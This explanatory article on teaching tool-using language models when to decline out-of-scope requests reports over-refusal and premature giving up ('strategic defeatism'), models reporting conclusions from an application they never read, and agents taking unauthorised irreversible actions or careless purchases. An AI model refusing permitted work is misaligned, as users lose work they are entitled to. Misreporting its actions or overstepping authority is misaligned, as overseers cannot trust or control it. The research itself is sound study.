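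All the models in the table are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones may need less correction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a case study of a financial-aid task with the tool for reading applications removed. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash called other tools and reported conclusions as though they had read the application. In a case where the tools were insufficient, GPT-5.5 told the user that the required tool was unavailable, and Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered three ways to proceed. These single cases give no failure rates, but they suggest that large models of 2026 can already respond in the way the smaller ones had to learn. For such models, imitation may be less necessary as a first step, and the pairs could focus on the near misses they still get wrong.

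## Tests on new tools, new wordings and longer tasks

Developers can't write a preference pair for every tool and request a model will meet, so training a model to decline is useful only if the behaviour carries over to new tools and requests. Preference training on When2Call carried over to BFCL's irrelevance questions, but many of those have obvious mismatches between request and tool and take only a single turn.

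### Kinds of request that the training left out

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test that used text tasks instead of tools. They trained models to do a few kinds of task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to refuse everything else with "I cannot answer that." They then measured how often the models refused kinds of task that were not in the training. The models could have attempted these tasks, so the requests resemble forbidden ones more than requests for a missing tool. But the learning problem is similar, because the model sees a few kinds of request to refuse and has to work out which others to refuse.

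The simplest method was a system prompt with instructions on what to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trained the model to imitate correct answers and refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of responses in which refusal was preferred for irrelevant requests and rejected for relevant ones. Another method did not fine-tune the model, but used a probe on its activations to determine whether to let it answer.

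The last method, circuit breakers, comes from research on dangerous requests. It keeps the model's activations on relevant requests close to what they were and pushes those on irrelevant requests in an unrelated direction, which makes the output incoherent. Asked to write a letter to one's younger self, one such model produced strings of "words words TV".

The table shows two experiments on Mistral 7B. The training included two kinds of irrelevant request in the first experiment and six in the second. In both, the unfamiliar requests were general questions and instructions. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's work on permitted tasks with reference answers.

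| Method | Unfamiliar requests refused (two kinds, six kinds) | Valid requests refused | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42%, 28% | 10%, 16% | 0.25, 0.15 |
| SFT | 28%, 52% | 1%, 0% | 0.46, 0.26 |
| DPO | 54%, 78% | 1%, 1% | 0.21, 0.23 |
| Circuit breakers | 79%, 96% | 10%, 16% | 0.25, 0.14 |
| SFT, then circuit breakers | 54%, 64% | 7%, 26% | 0.46, 0.27 |
| Probe | 91%, 93% | 19%, 4% | none |

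DPO refused 26 percentage points more of the unfamiliar requests than SFT in both experiments, and it refused only 1% of valid ones. Every trained method refused at least 95% of the kinds of irrelevant request used in training, so a test on familiar requests would not have shown these differences. DPO did worse than SFT on permitted work, especially in the first experiment, where its score was less than half of SFT's. Some of that gap may reflect style, since SFT imitates the same sort of reference answer used for scoring.

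Yunis and colleagues conclude that SFT works best when the irrelevant examples are diverse, and that circuit breakers do well when they are not. They based this mainly on experiments that added more kinds of irrelevant task while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The table only partly supports their conclusion, because even with six kinds of irrelevant request, the model trained with SFT accepted nearly half of the unfamiliar ones. SFT is the better choice only if performance on the permitted tasks matters a lot, as it does in most deployments. SFT is also easier to tune, because a small change in the number of training steps can greatly change the results of circuit breakers.

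Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in a longer version of the paper, report that DPO improved as the irrelevant examples became more varied. In another test, which resembles offering a near-miss tool, the model had to do one kind of summarising, such as summarising news, and refuse all others. DPO did this very well when the training included other kinds of summarising to refuse, and poorly when it didn't. Circuit breakers and the probe did well either way. Kovalenko and Redchych found something similar with tools: practice at declining when a tool was absent did not help the model decline when the tools present were unsuitable. DPO's training pairs therefore probably need to include near misses.

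Circuit breakers look better in the table than they would in use. Yunis and colleagues detected refusals by searching the first 30 characters of a reply for words such as "cannot", "unable" and "sorry", and for circuit breakers they also counted repetitive gibberish as a refusal. Gibberish would stop a bad call to the student-records tool, but it wouldn't tell the user that the tool lacks grades.

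### Set phrases

Searching replies for a few words can detect refusals when training has taught the model one fixed refusal. But such a model can look worse than it is if the test expects different words. Ross and colleagues suspect this happened to their trained models on When2Call. The table compares the models' F1 scores on the prepared answers with those for their free replies.

| Model and training | Prepared answers | Free replies | Difference |
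|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, imitation | 49.4 | 57.1 | 7.7 |
| 8B, RPO | 52.4 | 66.1 | 13.7 |
| 4B, imitation | 48.1 | 48.6 | 0.5 |
| 4B, RPO | 51.0 | 64.3 | 13.3 |

Suppose training has made "I can't retrieve grades with the tools I have" by far the most probable reply to the grades request. The prepared refusal might be "Apologies, but academic results are beyond my access", which expresses the same decision in words the model would hardly ever use. Wording doesn't lower the probability of the prepared tool call in this way, because a call to `get_student_record` has practically one correct form. The model could therefore rank the call above the prepared refusal and still refuse when it writes its own reply.

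The preference loss encourages this because it favours one particular wording and doesn't make other refusals more likely. This is consistent with the larger differences after RPO, but it doesn't explain why imitation, which also teaches particular wordings, produced a difference of 7.7 points in one model and almost none in the other. GPT-4 Turbo may also have judged leniently.

A user needs only one good refusal, so a fixed phrase does little harm unless the model learns it without learning when to use it. Kovalenko and Redchych's first model did this when it denied having tools that were in its prompt. Training on many wordings of each refusal, paired with examples where the same wordings are wrong because a tool fits, would make it harder for the model to rely on the phrase alone. A benchmark could also offer several versions of each prepared answer and add up their probabilities. Neither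 change would take many resources, though nobody has yet shown how much of the gap they would close.

### Refusing too much

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope. Training cuts the share of these that end in a bad call by 34.4 percentage points, the same reduction in failures that DPO achieved on Yin and colleagues' no-tool test. It also makes the model refuse an extra 5% of the valid requests.

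```
bad calls prevented     =  50 × 0.344 ≈ 17
valid requests refused  = 950 × 0.05  ≈ 47
```

The model now refuses nearly three additional valid requests for every bad call it avoids. This trade-off might be good for a tool that issues refunds, but it is very bad for one that looks up enrolment years. The number of additional refusals would about equal the number of bad calls avoided if 13% of requests were out of scope.

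The five-point rise is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a rise of one point, only nine or ten more valid requests would be refused. In the scoping experiments, DPO even reduced refusals of valid requests, from 10% and 16% with the prompt alone to 1%, probably because of its mirror pairs.

Some of the newest large models already too often hold back when they should act, at least on reasoning puzzles. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model could act, ask about someone's preference, ask what the group was trying to achieve, or, if no apartment could meet the requirements, propose the smallest permitted change to them. The tasks came in pairs, and the model should act in only one task of each pair. For example, if a person's preference between two apartments is unknown but the same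 apartment is best either way, the model should choose it without asking.

GPT-6-Astra made the wrong decision on 321 of 4,320 tasks, and in 303 of those it should have acted. It erred on 14% of the tasks that called for action and less than 1% of the others. For Claude-5-Sonnet, the rates were 22% and 4%. GPT-6-Astra also recognised all 720 requests that were impossible as stated, which are the closest this benchmark comes to out-of-scope requests. The models had no tools, so the results can't show how they would treat a near-miss tool. But the results suggest that further training to ask or decline might make such models fail to act even more often.

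Instructions on how to reply also changed the decisions. Li and colleagues built 540 pairs of tasks that shared selected surface features. GPT-6-Astra got both tasks right in 77% of these pairs with the original prompt, and in 98% when the prompt stated the allowed decisions and the content each needed. In a separate comparison, pair accuracy rose from 89% to 95% when the prompt also required evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. Reminding the model that it could ask or propose changes had little effect.

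For tool use, a similar prompt could require the model to quote the part of a tool's description that covers the request before calling the tool. This resembles the chosen reasoning in the grades example and would be easy to try before any training. It is not known whether it would help with near-miss tools.

### Giving up on a task that is possible

A model can also over-refuse partway through a task. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 47 tasks in simulated messaging, shopping, travel and finance software with more than 300 tools. The starting data vary, and tool calls sometimes fail unpredictably. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, while three human volunteers with the same tools and instructions completed 93.6%.

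GPT-5.1 scored only 19.1%. After a recoverable error, it often politely gave up instead of trying again or finding another route, which Li and colleagues call "strategic defeatism". It averaged 2.6 successful calls per task, against 10.1 for the volunteers, so it was stopping early, but these averages don't show how many of its failures came from giving up.

A request is still within a tool's scope after a temporary error, and the right response is usually to retry. Pairs that show only a request, a list of tools and a first response can't teach this, because no error has happened yet. Suitable pairs would start after a failed call and mark a sensible retry as better than a refusal. The training data would also need pairs in which the tool is no longer available and retrying is pointless.

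Persistence alone wouldn't fix these agents, because they can also be overconfident. In the same benchmark, an agent added an item to a shopping cart and checked out without noticing that the cart already held something else. Training an agent never to give up could easily lead to more purchases like that.

### Why one step at a time may not be enough

In a longer task, the limits of the tools may become apparent only after the model has done some useful work. Suppose a user wants student 4417's enrolment year and grades in one email to the parents, and the assistant has an email tool and a records tool that returns the enrolment year. The model should call the records tool, report the year, say that it can't get the grades and ask whether to send the email anyway. A preference pair that ends at the first call doesn't cover the steps after it, while preferring a refusal of the whole request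 would teach the model to discard the part it can do.

Each decision changes what happens next, so a model that has learned to act differently will reach situations that its training conversations never contained. A step that looks best when the original model finishes the task may not be best when the retrained model finishes it.

Liu and colleagues encountered this problem in *Agents' Last Doubt*. Their remedy, SURE-Act, adds a small controller model without changing the agent's weights. Before each turn, the controller picks one of four kinds of action: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then writes the question or call.

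To get training data, Liu and colleagues copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. They tried each permitted kind of action in a separate copy, let the original agent finish the task, and scored the outcome:

```
score = success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error
```

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. λ and η set the size of the penalties. The controller learned to predict these outcomes and to rank the actions available at the same point. Its training data therefore resemble preference pairs that also record how much better one option turned out to be.

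Every score was based on a single intervention, after which the agent carried on alone. When the controller kept intervening throughout the task, the agent's benchmark score was 0.07 lower than with no controller, so choices that look good individually can evidently make the overall result worse. The researchers then made the controller step aside for the rest of the task once it had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, it intervened at about 23% of decision points, and the agent scored 0.034 higher than with no controller.

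The controller raised the average score by 0.022 to 0.058 for agents of three sizes on task families it had not trained on. For two of the three sizes, the gain could be due to the particular families in the test. The experiments also did not establish that the controller's learned choices work better than a fixed schedule that intervenes about as often. Critical errors rose in every evaluation that reported them, which is a concern for anyone using the controller with a tool that issues refunds.

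SURE-Act estimates consequences, which a pair labelled only "chosen" and "rejected" does not capture. But it would do little for the grades request, because its four options do not include telling the user that the tools fall short. All four would fail, so the controller could at best pick the least harmful one. SURE-Act would need to add telling the user as a fifth option, with credit for using it correctly.

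When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A single trial run is therefore an unreliable basis for marking one step in a preference pair as chosen and the other as rejected.

### Sending doubtful requests to a second model

Another approach is to send a request to a second model when the first is unsure. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a dialogue service that assigns requests to fixed intents, described in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. A small, fast classifier handles each request first. A separate score measures how poorly the request matches patterns in the training data, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the request goes to a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B. That model chooses among the classifier's three best guesses and "out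 of scope".

The second model needed no real out-of-scope examples for training. Each ordinary request supplied two training examples. One listed the correct intent among the candidates, and the other listed three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the right answer. This method is the same as replacing a request's tools with unsuitable ones, and it could supply preference pairs just as easily.

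When every request from the company's own service went to the second model, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests that model caught from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so almost half of the requests it labelled out of scope were in scope. Sending it only the doubtful requests worked about as well as sending it all of them. The system was weakest on a gaming dataset with a poor first classifier, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy on in-scope requests from 60% to 55%.

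For a tool-using model, routing would add a check when the model decides how to handle a request, without retraining the main model. The second model could be one trained on preference pairs, so that its over-refusals affect only doubtful requests. But a score based on familiarity might not send it the grades request, which closely resembles requests the records tool does serve. Probes of activations could provide a different signal, although the most accurate ones predict whether the model needs a tool, and it clearly needs one for grades.

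### Looking for the missing tool

A model may decline a request too soon if a suitable tool exists elsewhere. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a large organisation whose departments rename, split, merge and remove tools over six successive versions. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in the Codex agent software, completed 42.3% of the tasks.

The agents had less trouble finding the right tools than rejecting the wrong ones. The best system retrieved 90% of the tools on the reference path, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were on that path. When Qiao and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, only the relevant current tools, its success rate rose, but it did not rise further when they also gave the model the most efficient sequence of calls. A catalogue full of overlapping and outdated tools contains many that almost fit a request, so practice at comparing requests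 with tool descriptions should help here too.

The paper's remedy, STEWARD, is a manager that keeps a library of working procedures, updates it as tools change and gives the agent tools and advice. If the agent lacks something it needs during a task, the manager searches for more. With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding a tool search during the task raised the success rate by 8.7 percentage points compared with selecting tools only at the start. The full system averaged 39.0% across the six versions, compared with 36.4% for the best rival method.

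Δτ-Bench keeps every capability available in some form by design, so an agent that never gives up loses only time. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the agent would ever stop searching for a grades tool that doesn't exist. STEWARD has no rule for when to stop searching. Preference pairs could teach one by ranking a search above an immediate refusal, and a refusal above another search once earlier ones have failed.

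An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that no tool exists. In ComplexMCP, Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of tasks with all the tools listed in its prompt, 36.9% when it had to search for them as it worked, and 27.7% when software selected the 60 tools most similar to the request. Li and colleagues suggest that a search by meaning misses tools for steps the request never mentions, such as unblocking a contact before sending them a message. An agent that takes a failed search as proof will decline requests it could have fulfilled. It is probably better to include the whole list of tools when it fits in the prompt, though the list in ComplexMCP took about 30,000 tokens.

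### Building a new tool

If the search finds nothing, a model might write the tool itself. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried this for agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. The system builds tools in advance. It collects an agent's failures, and a language model separates those that a new tool might have prevented from those caused by a badly written argument or a noisy search. If no existing tool's description is close enough to the need, GPT-5 writes a new tool in Python. The system adds the tool to its library only if it runs safely on a trial input, passes a review by a separately prompted language model, and doesn't duplicate an existing tool.

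The new tools, written by GPT-5, raised average accuracy by one to three percentage points for agents of three sizes, including on benchmarks that were not used to create them. When the small Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the tools instead, the agents scored lower on the two benchmarks tested than they did without new tools. Some agents were also overconfident in their tools and chose the output of a faulty new tool over a correct result they already had from an old one.

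Preference training can teach a model to report a gap, and a system like ToolSmith can sometimes fill that gap for the next user. However, ToolSmith's successful tools mostly combined steps the agent could already take, such as identifying the person in a photograph before searching for facts about them. New code would not let the assistant look up student 4417's grades, because the school has not given it access to the database that holds them.
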